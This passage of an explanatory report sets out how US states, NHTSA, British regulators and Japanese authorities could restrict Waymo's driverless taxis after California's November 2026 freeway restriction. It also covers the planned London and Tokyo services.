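The owners' positions are harder to compare. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that robotaxis were not GM's core business, and GM could use Cruise's technology in the cars it already sold. Alphabet doesn't sell cars, so it has no similar use for Waymo's engineers. Waymo still earns fares on city streets, while Cruise was bringing in almost nothing when GM gave up on it. The freeway pause therefore puts much less financial pressure on Alphabet than the full suspension put on GM. That would change if the restriction spread to city streets, or if Waymo's planned services, including the one in Tokyo, needed freeways to make money.

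## Other US states and the federal government

California's order did not apply in Arizona, Texas or Florida, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami on the day the order took effect. Each state's power to order a similar stop depends on what it requires before a driverless car can carry passengers. Texas issues an authorisation that it can restrict, but the process is slow. Arizona relies mostly on a company's own written statement, and Florida issues no permit for driverless service. No official in the three states appears to have commented publicly on the ban or the pause by early December.

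### Texas

Texas opened its roads to driverless cars in 2017 without requiring state approval. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires businesses to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (Texas DMV) before carrying passengers or goods without a human driver. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Each day a company operates without authorisation is a separate misdemeanour.

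The authorisation is easy to get. The company must describe its vehicles and acknowledge in writing that they can obey traffic law, have a recording device, comply with federal standards, are insured, and can bring themselves to a safe stop if the driving system fails. Emergency services must receive a plan explaining how to reach the company's support staff, tow the car and tell whether it is driving itself. The department must approve any complete application. There is no fee, and the authorisation does not expire.

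Texas requires no separate permission for freeways, so Waymo could add them in Austin without asking the state to judge how its cars drive on them. California's DMV, by contrast, must be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before it issues a permit, and it approves new areas step by step.

The Texas DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation if a car is "not in safe operational condition" and endangers the public. To meet the second condition, the driving must have caused serious bodily injury or be likely to cause it. The Texas Penal Code defines this as an injury that kills, creates a substantial risk of death, permanently disfigures someone or causes a lasting loss of bodily function. The department has taken public complaints since enforcement began, as it announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), but warns that it is unlikely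 to act on cases below this threshold.

If the department does want to act, it has to follow a fixed procedure:

1. It sends the company a notice with its evidence and the penalty it intends to impose, and allows a reasonable period to correct the problem.
2. If the company corrects the problem and certifies how it did so, the department imposes no penalty.
3. Otherwise the department issues a decision. The company has ten days to request a review, and the department has ten more to complete it.
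4. The penalty takes effect when the decision becomes final. If the company requests no review, that is the eleventh day after the decision.
5. The company can then request a hearing before a separate state office. If the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the final decision, the restriction ends automatically.

California restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident. If the same thing had happened in Austin on 5 November, and the Texas DMV had issued its notice and decision that day, a company that did not respond could still have driven on freeways until 16 November. A real case would take longer, because the law also requires time for repairs.

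The department can suspend an authorisation immediately only for failure to keep paperwork up to date, and the law requires it to use the slower procedure for dangerous driving.

Texas would also have had a harder case to prove. Nobody was hurt at Burlingame, so the department would have had to show that serious injury was likely. The known entries into freeway work zones happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, not in Austin. Texas could have argued that cars with the same software would make the same mistake in Austin, but the law refers to the condition of "an automated motor vehicle" and its operation in Texas. That wording fits a defect in one car, such as failing brakes, better than a misjudgement shared by a whole fleet, and a company could argue that each of its cars was in working order.

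Texas's remedy also differs from California's. California acted because the problem came back after a software update. In Texas, a company that received a notice in May could have responded with a certificate describing the June update, and the department would probably have had to restart the process with a new notice in November.

Texas could have imposed a freeway restriction on Waymo, since state law allows "restrictions on the operation of the vehicle", but not as quickly or on the same grounds. It would have even less authority to ban all companies' driverless cars from freeways by a general rule, because the law forbids state agencies to adopt regulations that discriminate against automated vehicles "with respect to road usage".

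Texas cities have no such powers. The City of Austin tells residents that it cannot regulate self-driving cars and instead shares its knowledge of local transport with the Texas DMV and the companies. Local police can still enforce traffic law, and the company that holds the authorisation receives the ticket.

### Arizona and Florida

Arizona had more direct evidence of the work-zone problem than Texas or Florida, because six of the thirteen work-zone entries behind Waymo's June recall happened in Phoenix. But its law gives the state less power to respond. Under rules the legislature put into statute in 2021, a company gives the Arizona Department of Transportation a plan for how police should deal with its cars and a written statement that the cars comply with federal law, can obey traffic law, can stop safely after a failure, and are registered and insured. The department does not approve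 a list of roads, so it has no equivalent of the permit condition that California used.

In March 2018, eight days after an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, Governor Doug Ducey directed the transportation department to suspend Uber's testing and operation of self-driving cars on every road in the state. He did this without a detailed enforcement procedure like the one Texas has now.

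Ducey's order shows that Arizona can act quickly when its governor wants to. It is weaker evidence that the state could have issued something like California's freeway restriction, because Ducey acted after a death and before the 2021 statute. It is less certain that a governor could do the same today to a company that had filed the required statement and injured nobody.

Florida stopped requiring a human operator in 2019. Its law treats the driving system as the operator while it is engaged, requires vehicles to be insured and able to come to a safe stop, and prevents local governments from adding their own requirements. Companies do not need a state permit for driverless service.

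Florida therefore could not have copied the California order, which added a condition to two permits. Miami police can enforce traffic law against a Waymo and stop it if it is unsafe, as they can with any other vehicle. Keeping Waymo's whole fleet off freeways would probably take a new law or a court order.

### What officials said after 17 November

*The Phoenix Focal*, a local news site, quoted California's DMV and Waymo but no Arizona official in its article on the loss of freeway rides in Phoenix, *Waymo Halts Freeway Robotaxi Service Nationwide After California Regulator Flags 'Imminent Hazard'* (Focal News, 2026). No statement from the Texas DMV, Florida's motor vehicle agency or the three states' governors could be found either. These officials had little reason to take a position immediately, since Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides, so their silence does not mean they were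 satisfied with its driving.

Phoenix police did comment on a different incident three days after the pause became public. On 20 November, a Waymo with no passengers drove through police tape around a crash that had seriously injured two people, according to Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026). Waymo said the tape had come loose from a patrol car and fallen in front of its vehicle, which then inched forward and stopped when an officer signalled. The incident happened on a city street, so the freeway pause would not have prevented it.

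In the statement that Potter reported, Waymo says it is working with "other state officials" to resume freeway driving. Waymo has not named them. They could be officials in Arizona, Texas or Florida, or in other California agencies such as the Highway Patrol.

### What NHTSA can do

NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers and enforce traffic law. This division is harder to apply to a robotaxi because its software is part of the vehicle and also drives it. Texas law, for example, makes the driving system the car's legal operator. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, NHTSA can treat the error as a vehicle defect, and a state can treat it as bad driving. Waymo's work-zone problem led to a federal recall in June and a state restriction in November.

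NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they must report any safety defect they find and fix it for free. Most recalls begin with these reports. NHTSA can also open an investigation, demand information and order a recall, but it must give the manufacturer a chance to respond before making a final decision. It does not issue operating permits, so it cannot keep a company off freeways by changing its permit.

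A recall can still restrict where cars drive if the manufacturer chooses that remedy, as Waymo did in the spring of 2026. On 20 April, one of its unoccupied cars came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The resulting recall covered 3,791 cars, all of which were estimated to have the defect.

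As its first remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain for all of them the same day, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded road with a higher speed limit. The effect resembles that of California's freeway restriction, but Waymo set these limits itself and could change them as it developed a final fix.

A month after the first remedy, flash floods in Atlanta delayed a handful of Waymos, and one needed to be recovered. Waymo paused its service there. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the company also paused service in Dallas and Houston during severe weather. The Atlanta cars may have been on slower roads that the remedy never covered, so the floods there do not prove that it failed.

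The recall over freeway work zones followed in June and was Waymo's sixth, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo had said in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, thirteen entries in 38 days would be about one for every 29,000 passages. But Waymo's total includes city streets, where it does most of its driving, so the failure rate at freeway closures must have been higher.

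NHTSA does not have to approve a software fix before cars use it, but it can investigate afterwards whether the fix worked. In November 2026, it opened an investigation into a separate Waymo fix, meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses, as Dnistran reported in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Burlingame raises the same question about the work-zone fix, but NHTSA does not appear to have announced a similar investigation of it by early December.

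The school-bus case also shows that NHTSA can do little at short notice. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Its letter listed 19 cases of a Waymo illegally passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA official Tanya Topka then wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to, and whether it had fixed the software (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

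Waymo had refused the district's request and initially disputed that its cars threatened students, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The violations continued, and by March the district's police had issued 25 tickets since the previous August, each of which Waymo had paid on time. No child had been hit. The district could fine Waymo and NHTSA could question it, but neither controlled a permit that it could limit to hours outside school, and the Texas DMV's authorisation system was not yet enforceable.

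### Bills in Congress

If NHTSA has a safety standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law generally bars states from enforcing a different one. NHTSA has no standard for how a driverless car should handle a construction zone, so states such as California have more room to set their own.

Some members of Congress have tried to limit states' power to regulate automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017, would have stopped states from setting their own rules for the design, construction or performance of these vehicles. States would have kept control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law, provided they did not use those powers to restrict performance unreasonably. The Senate never passed its own version. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, sponsored a new SELF DRIVE Act in 2026 that would also limit state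 rules on how automated driving systems perform.

No such clause limited the DMV in November, but one could have made the freeway restriction easier to challenge. Waymo could have argued that California's conditions for lifting the restriction were a performance standard, which only the federal government could have set under the 2017 bill. California could have answered that it was deciding who may drive on its roads, which is close to licensing, and a court would have had to settle the dispute.

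Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from San Mateo, introduced another bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, in July 2026. Supporters said it would set nationwide standards to keep automated vehicles from obstructing emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Pho (2026) was more cautious in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, writing that the standards would do this "on paper".

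Mullin's bill came more than three months before the Interstate 280 incident. National standards could give Arizona and Florida a protection their own laws lack. They might also prevent California from setting stricter ones, depending on the final text. No member of Congress appears to have cited the freeway ban for or against either bill.

### Whether California caused the nationwide pause

Waymo stopped in states that had not ordered it to. This could be evidence that such orders are less necessary, or that the company stopped only because one state had the power to force it to. Nobody appears to have argued publicly for either view in those terms.

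Waymo comes closest to the first. It described the pause outside California as its own decision to evaluate its performance, though it did not claim that this made state orders unnecessary. Jonathan Handel, a technology lawyer who has testified before California officials about self-driving cars, is closer to the second. After the police-tape incident in Phoenix, he called for enforceable safety rules and independent research, because "we're not getting the whole story" from Waymo. He did not say what caused the freeway pause.

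Waymo's actions in spring 2026 support the first view. It restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, and it paused service in whole cities during floods, all without any known state order. Waymo has a reputation to protect, which gives it good reason to stop its cars before a regulator does.

The timing in November, however, makes it likely that California's order, or the knowledge that it was coming, led to the pause in the other states too. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after its cars entered a work zone. In November it did so six days after the incident, on the day of California's order. If the incident alone had been enough, Waymo could have stopped several days earlier. The dates are not proof, because Waymo may have spent those days investigating the problem or discussing it with the DMV.

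Waymo's refusal in Austin is further evidence that it does not always stop when officials ask. The request there would have disrupted its service more than a freeway pause, since it covered all driving in the city at busy times of day. Still, Waymo kept operating while it disagreed with the school district about the danger, and nobody could quickly overrule it.

Even if a company always stops promptly, someone must still decide when it should resume. Waymo returned to freeways after both of its spring restrictions, and both times its cars later drove into another work zone. Outside California, Waymo could decide for itself that its cars were ready to return.

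Uber had already suspended its self-driving tests in every city when Arizona Governor Doug Ducey issued his order in 2018. The order took no more cars off the road, but it meant Uber could no longer decide on its own to resume testing in Arizona. California's restriction now likewise prevents Waymo from deciding on its own to resume freeway driving, but only in California. If Waymo returned to freeways in Austin first, the Texas DMV would have to give it notice and time to correct any problem before it could impose a restriction. In Miami, there would be no state permit to restrict.

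## Britain: the planned London service

The day after the nationwide pause became public, Robinson (2026) reported in the British magazine Auto Express that Waymo had temporarily stopped driverless driving on American motorways after a spate of incidents. The headline of the article, *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, also included a question about what this meant for the UK.

California's freeway ban changes little in Britain for now. It has no force there, and Waymo's test cars in London have a trained specialist at the wheel. The ban could matter later, when Waymo asks British regulators to let it remove that person. Neither the Department for Transport nor Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, appears to have commented publicly on the ban by early December, and Waymo does not appear to have announced any change to its London plan.

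### Where the plan stands

Waymo (2025) announced in October 2025 that it intended to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. It would start with a small supervised fleet in a 259-square-kilometre area, according to New Mobility News' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025). That is about a sixth of Greater London. In January 2026, the company hoped to begin a pilot service in April and open to the public as soon as September, but Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026) noted that the dates depended on rules the government had not yet introduced.

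Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had started to drive themselves in London in April, as a test with specialists behind the wheel. Its staff had previously driven the cars by hand for tens of thousands of miles, and the company used data from those drives to train the software in a simulated London. It still aimed to launch that year.

September passed without a driverless service. According to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026), none of the three groups planning one in London had formally applied for the required permit by mid-October. No application by Waymo appears to have become public since. One step of the process alone can take six weeks, so a launch in 2026 is very unlikely.

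Waymo had missed its September date two months before the ban, so the ban did not cause this delay. Wright suggests a political reason: Keir Starmer's government had agreed an accelerated timetable in 2025, but Andy Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the pace.

Waymo does not appear to have said whether its London service would use motorways. In *Mind the cab*, Burnett (2026) expected that the service might be geographically restricted at first. London's main motorways stop in the suburbs, so a service in the inner city could operate without them. Trips to Heathrow Airport would be most affected, since the usual route from central London is the M4.

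### Three decisions before a driverless ride

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is Britain's main law on self-driving cars. The government intends it to take full effect in the second half of 2027, but brought forward the part on passenger services so that small pilots could start sooner. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for an automated passenger service (APS) permit, which allows paid rides without a driver.

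*Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, sets out three separate approvals that a company needs. First, the Vehicle Certification Agency decides whether the car can drive itself safely and legally, and in what operational design domain. If the car passes, it goes on an official list. Then TfL must consent to the service. Finally, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides on behalf of the Transport Secretary whether to grant the permit, after consulting the emergency services and road authorities that the service would substantially affect.

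If TfL refuses consent, the application ends, and the law provides no specific right of appeal. Local bodies in California have much less power. San Diego's transit agency, for example, could only protest against Waymo's expansion.

TfL has six weeks to answer the DVSA's request for consent. If it misses the deadline, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. TfL can answer only yes or no, so if it wants a smaller fleet or different streets, it has to persuade the company to change the application before the formal request arrives.

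Under the guidance, local authorities do not have to assess how well a car drives, because the two national agencies do that. But the Act sets no criteria for consent and leaves local authorities considerable discretion, so TfL could probably cite the California ban as one reason for refusing. A refusal based mainly on driving ability, however, would overlap with the agencies' work. In October, TfL was drafting its own guidance for applicants and had not given a publication date.

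The government divided these roles deliberately. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter to the London Assembly, senior Department for Transport official Connick (2026) explained that a national permit keeps safety standards the same across the country, while local authorities judge the effects on their own streets. He added in June that the government had no plans to change the roles.

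TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, pointed out that the veto also does not cover driverless cars used for shopping and food deliveries, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

### Could a permit exclude only motorways?

British regulators have at least two ways, with slightly different effects, to bar a robotaxi service from motorways without restricting the rest of the service.

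The Vehicle Certification Agency could leave motorways out of the car's operational design domain, which can be as specific as a list of streets. The car then could not drive itself on a motorway, with or without passengers. This would come closest to California's freeway restriction.

The DVSA could instead exclude motorways in the permit, which must specify the areas where the company may provide its service and can include further limits. But under the Act, a company provides a service in an area only if it carries passengers there, so leaving motorways out of the permitted area would not by itself stop empty cars from using them. The DVSA could prevent this by also requiring the company to keep empty cars off motorways.

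An APS permit exempts a company from taxi and private hire law only while it operates in the permitted area. If a driverless Waymo carried someone along an excluded motorway, it would breach the permit and also lose the exemption for that stretch, so it would count as a private hire vehicle without a licensed driver.

Waymo could also leave motorways out of its application, perhaps to make TfL's consent easier to get. To add them later, it would have to ask the DVSA to vary the permit and get TfL's consent again. TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the London Assembly that TfL has "no further ongoing role" after cars are on the street. That is true of daily operation, which the DVSA monitors, but it understates TfL's power over expansion.

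A service needs consent from every licensing authority in whose area it carries passengers, which already makes many motorway trips difficult. Gatwick, Luton and Stansted airports lie outside Greater London, and a ride down the M23 to Gatwick could require the agreement of several councils. The government does not expect any pilot to cross a licensing boundary. Heathrow is inside Greater London, so a motorway exclusion would affect an early service most on the M4.

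A motorway-only exclusion would also protect less than California's does. The Westway, an elevated dual carriageway in west London, has fast traffic and long stretches without traffic lights, but it is not legally a motorway. A robotaxi could misread a lane closure there just as it could on the M4. A regulator worried about what happened near Burlingame would do better to list the excluded roads, or to set a speed limit above which the cars may not drive themselves.

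No British official appears to have proposed a motorway exclusion.

### Restricting a service after launch

The DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw an APS permit without the company's agreement. The government's guidance gives a series of traffic infractions and a crash as examples of reasons to restrict a service. Neither requires an injury, so the DVSA could probably act on a case like Burlingame more easily than the Texas DMV could.

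It is less clear how fast the DVSA could act. Before making a final decision, it must notify TfL and consider TfL's response, though it does not need TfL's consent. The guidance gives no timescale for this stage. California restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame incident, but Britain has not yet used its procedure because no company has run a driverless service under a permit.

Britain will also be able to reconsider early, because the first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). A company must apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. With a 12-month permit, the DVSA would review the company's record again after six to ten months.

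That record could include work-zone entries without a collision, which American crash reports leave out. The DVSA can make collecting and sharing information a condition of the permit, so it could require Waymo to report every entry into a closed lane and the number of closures its cars passed correctly.

### The careful and competent driver

Under the 2024 Act, self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Gulf News' *Waymo to bring its driverless taxis to London in 2026* described this as a rule Waymo would have to meet. Formally, the rule is part of the full system due in 2027. During the pilots, the Vehicle Certification Agency lists cars under a 2018 law if they can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances. The agency may still consider the newer standard, since a company that passes the pilot will need to meet it soon afterwards.

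Waymo's figures compare its cars with average human drivers, not with that standard. The average includes people driving drunk, tired or too fast, so careful drivers presumably crash less often. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's 82 percent reduction would shrink to 64 percent. They would do better than Waymo only if their injury crash rate were less than a fifth of the average. So Waymo probably meets the standard on injury crashes on American city streets.

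The work-zone entries are harder to reconcile with it. A careful driver does not pass between cones into a lane where people are working, then do it again after a correction. Densham (2025), in *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, a commentary for the charity Cycling UK, asked whether "competent" was too low a bar and suggested that the software should have to pass a driving test without even a minor fault. Driving into a coned-off lane would surely fail that test. He also observed that careful drivers do more than obey the Highway Code, for instance by slowing down near a school even when the limit allows them to go faster.

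After the ban, Torchinsky (2026) argued in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* that a self-driving car needs to understand much more than traffic rules and the physics of driving. He was writing about the United States, but the British standard also seems to require that kind of understanding. The standard does not specify how many mistakes are too many. Careful drivers occasionally misread road closures too, and nobody has good figures on how often.

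### Why Uber and Wayve still use drivers

Uber and Wayve, a British company that makes self-driving software, have carried paying passengers in London since 3 September 2026. They call the service autonomous, but it is supervised, with a licensed driver in every car.

TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs and Uber's other cars, and the companies did not use an APS permit. Private hire law requires the operator, the vehicle and the driver to hold licences from the same authority. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the driver must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole trip, even while the software is driving.

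TfL approved up to 15 cars for a year (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). The cars are electric Ford Mustangs with cameras and small radar units. The companies would need the same permit as Waymo to remove the drivers. Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, said the permit process was "still playing out" and that it was unclear how long it would take (Associated Press, 2026, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*).

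Popa said the drivers were there for legal rather than technical reasons. The private hire licence the companies chose does require drivers, but that does not explain why they chose it. An APS permit can also cover trials with a safety driver, and by early September nobody in London had completed the first stage of applying for one. The private hire route let Uber and Wayve start earning fares without first proving to the Vehicle Certification Agency that the cars could drive themselves. The September launch does not show whether they could have met that technical requirement.

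Waymo could ask TfL for private hire licences too. It has not said it will, and its announced plan is for driverless rides. A supervised service would let it carry Londoners while it prepared its application, and the American freeway problem would be a much weaker objection with a licensed driver at the wheel.

Testing without passengers is easier still. A company can test on any road, including motorways, without a special permit if its cars are roadworthy and insured and a licensed person is ready to take control. Waymo could gather evidence on British motorways during the American pause, as it continues to do with specialists on California's freeways.

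### Supporters and sceptics before the ban

Most of the British debate about Waymo predates the ban. When the company announced its plan in October 2025, the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, welcomed it as a source of investment, jobs and accessible transport. Ministers estimate that self-driving vehicles could add £42 billion to the economy and create nearly 40,000 jobs by 2035. When applications for the self-driving pilot scheme opened in May, the roads minister, Simon Lightwood, stressed independent travel for disabled and older people, according to Highways News' *Applications open for operators to join UK self-driving vehicles pilot scheme*.

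Robin Spinks of the Royal National Institute of Blind People, who has been severely sight impaired since birth, made the same case, saying he hoped the cars would let blind people travel spontaneously and alone. James Gibson, executive director of Road Safety GB, cited Waymo's American crash record and favoured a "progressive yet measured" introduction. Waymo published both statements with its announcement. The freeway ban does not weaken Spinks's argument, since blind people can benefit greatly from a service limited to city streets. Gibson's advice to go step by step looks better after November, though he gave it a year earlier.

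The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) made the most detailed criticism on 12 October, a month before the ban. The committee, part of the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome the services. It doubted that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims in his evidence.

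The committee also worried about congestion, the jobs of private hire drivers, and passengers who might be assaulted or fall ill with no driver present. The cars on trial could not take wheelchairs, and no driver would be there to help disabled passengers get in. This is a serious objection to the ministers' claims about accessibility, at least for wheelchair users. Under the 2024 Act, the government must consider whether a permit would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, but it may still grant one to a company whose cars cannot carry wheelchairs.

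The committee's central recommendation was that TfL itself should issue and withdraw permits and cap the number of cars once the full law takes effect. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, was also seeking more powers over robotaxis by the beginning of November. In a YouGov poll for the committee, 42 percent of Londoners opposed robotaxis and 29 percent supported them, with safety and technical failure among the main worries.

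The committee has some reason to doubt the American evidence, since none of the cities in Waymo's comparison has left-hand driving or a street layout like London's. But the results were similar in cities as different as Phoenix and San Francisco, which makes it less likely that they depend on one kind of city.

A week after the committee's report, the transport writer and long-standing sceptic Christian Wolmar went further in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026). He thinks the cars will prove unworkable on crowded European streets. He gives the example of Holborn in central London, where people leaving the Underground cross the road all day and a cautious car would never get through. He had cycled past a test car stuck behind someone parking.

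He also called the companies' safety claims flimsy because the companies define safety as avoiding collisions. "Flimsy" is too harsh for crash figures based on more than 270 million miles, but he had identified a real gap in them. A month later, the DMV acted against cars that had not collided with anything. The ban does not support his prediction about Holborn, because he expected robotaxis to fail by stopping too often, and the cars at Burlingame kept going when they should have stopped.

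Densham's 2025 commentary for Cycling UK was less hostile. He accepted that software does not get tired or look at a phone, and he thought shared driverless cars could free parking space for cycle lanes. He worried about whether the cars would predict what cyclists and pedestrians do, such as a rider swerving around a pothole. He wanted more independent research and did not accept that Waymo could use a London trial to find and correct its errors, writing that "there must be no mistakes, from day one."

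No driver, human or automated, meets that standard, and a pilot exists partly to find faults. A more practical standard would be to find them while someone is still at the wheel. But that approach can still miss faults. Waymo had tested on American freeways for years before its cars began entering work zones in April 2026.

On 3 December, after the ban, the London Assembly called on the Mayor and TfL to study how public transport could use self-driving technology (*Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology*, 2026). Its committee had already recommended this kind of research in October, so the call is not evidence that the Assembly was reacting to California.

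### The Old Kent Road collision

Late on 27 June 2026, a Waymo test car hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in south London. The car was pulling out of a queue of traffic to turn right into a side street, and the motorcycle was coming the other way. A photograph spread on the social network Bluesky, where many people took it as proof that self-driving cars were dangerous.

Waymo told James O'Malley, a British writer who favours the technology, that one of its specialists was driving the car manually at the time of the collision. The company said that the collision was at low speed and that the motorcyclist could stand and walk afterwards and declined an ambulance. O'Malley reported this reply in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style ... hellscape* (2026), an essay published on 7 July. He added that the car had been driving itself along the road until it stopped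 in traffic, when the specialist switched the software off and pulled out.

He concluded that the collision was evidence for self-driving cars because it showed the risk of letting people drive. If Waymo's account is right, the people on Bluesky were wrong to blame the software. But one human error does not show that the software would have made the turn safely. It is also unclear why the specialist took over. The software may have been right to wait, or it may have been stuck in the way Wolmar describes.

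O'Malley's wider argument was stronger, though he overstated it. He acknowledged that the cars were unproven in London and had blocked traffic elsewhere, but wrote that "nobody is dying or getting hurt" in robotaxis' daily trips. Waymo's own figures include injury crashes, but far fewer than human drivers would have had, which is a better argument for his position. He wrote four months before the ban, and his comparison of London with San Francisco was about dense city streets, where the DMV still allows Waymo to drive.

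The public account of who was driving relies on Waymo's own statements. The company said it was cooperating with the local authorities' review. Once a car is on the official list, who was driving also affects liability, because the 2018 law requires the insurer to pay for an accident the car causes while driving itself. A permit condition requiring Waymo to share its driving records would let the DVSA check independently who was driving.

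## Japan: the planned Tokyo service

Waymo plans to carry its first driverless passengers in Tokyo in 2027. As of early December 2026, neither Waymo nor its Japanese partners appear to have confirmed or changed that date since the freeway pause. Japan's transport ministry and police do not appear to have commented on the pause.

The companies have not said that the Tokyo cars will use expressways, so the freeway problem would not necessarily delay a first service on ordinary streets. The problem could still come up when Waymo seeks approval, because Tokyo's streets have road works and police officers who direct traffic by hand.

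### The agreement with Nihon Kotsu and GO

Waymo's partners in Tokyo are Nihon Kotsu, Japan's largest taxi company, and GO, which runs a taxi-hailing app. The three companies announced their collaboration in December 2024. Since April 2025 they have tested cars on public roads in seven of Tokyo's wards, with Nihon Kotsu drivers on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*.

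On 14 September 2026, the three companies announced an agreement to prepare a commercial launch. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* describes a service that will run day and night and take bookings through the GO and Waymo apps. The fleet, whose starting size is unstated, will gradually grow to around 100 cars. That is small for Waymo, whose June recall in the United States covered 3,871 cars.

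*Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (Qingshan, 2026) reports that GO will design the service and deal with local taxi operators. Waymo will supply the driving technology and fleet management systems, while Nihon Kotsu will handle daily operations, depots and customer support. If the cars misread road works, Nihon Kotsu's staff could help on the spot or keep cars away from a known closure, but only Waymo could correct the software.

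*自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る｢Waymo｣日本交通､GOが描く商用化への道* (Ishii, 2026) says that fares will stay as they are and calls the plan Japan's first attempt to commercialise Level 4. Small driverless shuttles had already carried paying passengers on fixed routes in Japan, but the plan may be the first attempt with taxis.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in the announcement that the company had proved "over 15 times safer than human drivers", without specifying a type of crash. Her claim fits Waymo's published figures for serious-injury crashes, but not for all injury crashes.

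The 2027 date depends on approval from national and local authorities, and on Waymo and its partners finishing their checks of both the technology and their joint operations. Waymo could therefore postpone the launch without abandoning the agreement.

### Toyota's cars

Twelve days before California's ban took effect, Toyota (2026) announced that it would build robotaxis for Waymo, based on its electric bZ4X. Its Takaoka plant in Toyota City will assemble the cars and fit Waymo's hardware. The companies will begin "initial operations to test and validate" the cars in Japan in 2027, then send them to Britain and other Waymo markets in the following years.

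The Japanese version of the announcement, Toyota's *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), describes an initial operation that includes testing and validation. This wording is more compatible with carrying passengers in 2027 than the English wording is, but it doesn't commit the companies to doing so.

News reports were less careful. Jiji Press's *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) reported that Toyota would launch the country's first driverless taxis in 2027. News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* also forecast a service that year, but added that the companies had yet to decide where the cars would run and under what conditions. The September agreement is better evidence of a plan to carry passengers in 2027 because it states that intention directly.

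Neither announcement says whether the 100 or so Tokyo cars will include Toyotas. If Waymo starts with the models it already uses, a delay at Takaoka would not hold up the Tokyo launch.

Honda's earlier plan for driverless taxis in Tokyo failed because it depended on GM's money. Toyota intends to start making passenger cars with its own self-driving system in 2028, according to Jiji Press, which gives it an alternative if Waymo's plans slip.

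### The approvals a driverless taxi needs

Japan regulates a driverless taxi under three laws, which cover the car, its operation on the road and the carrying of paying passengers.

The transport ministry approves the car under the Road Transport Vehicle Act. It checks the self-driving system against national safety standards and sets the conditions under which the system may drive, such as roads, speeds and weather. These conditions are the Japanese equivalent of an operational design domain.

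The company then needs an operating permit under the Road Traffic Act, which has allowed Level 4 driving since April 2023. The permit comes from the prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian board that oversees the police. The company submits a plan that covers its cars, where and when they will drive, and how it will supervise them. The commission must grant the permit if the plan meets five criteria:

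- The cars can drive themselves without a driver.
- They will stay within the conditions set by the transport ministry.
- The company can carry out its legal duties, including supervision and its response to a crash.
- The cars are unlikely to obstruct other traffic seriously.
- The service carries people or goods in a way that benefits local residents.

The commission consults the transport ministry about the first two criteria and the local mayors about the last. In central Tokyo, those mayors are the heads of the wards where the cars will drive. Unlike Transport for London, the ward heads have no veto, because the commission only has to hear their opinions.

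A company needs a taxi licence under the Road Transportation Act to charge fares, and Nihon Kotsu already has one. Rules introduced in 2023 allow a licensed company to carry passengers without a driver if it assigns staff to the driver's other safety duties. These staff can work remotely.

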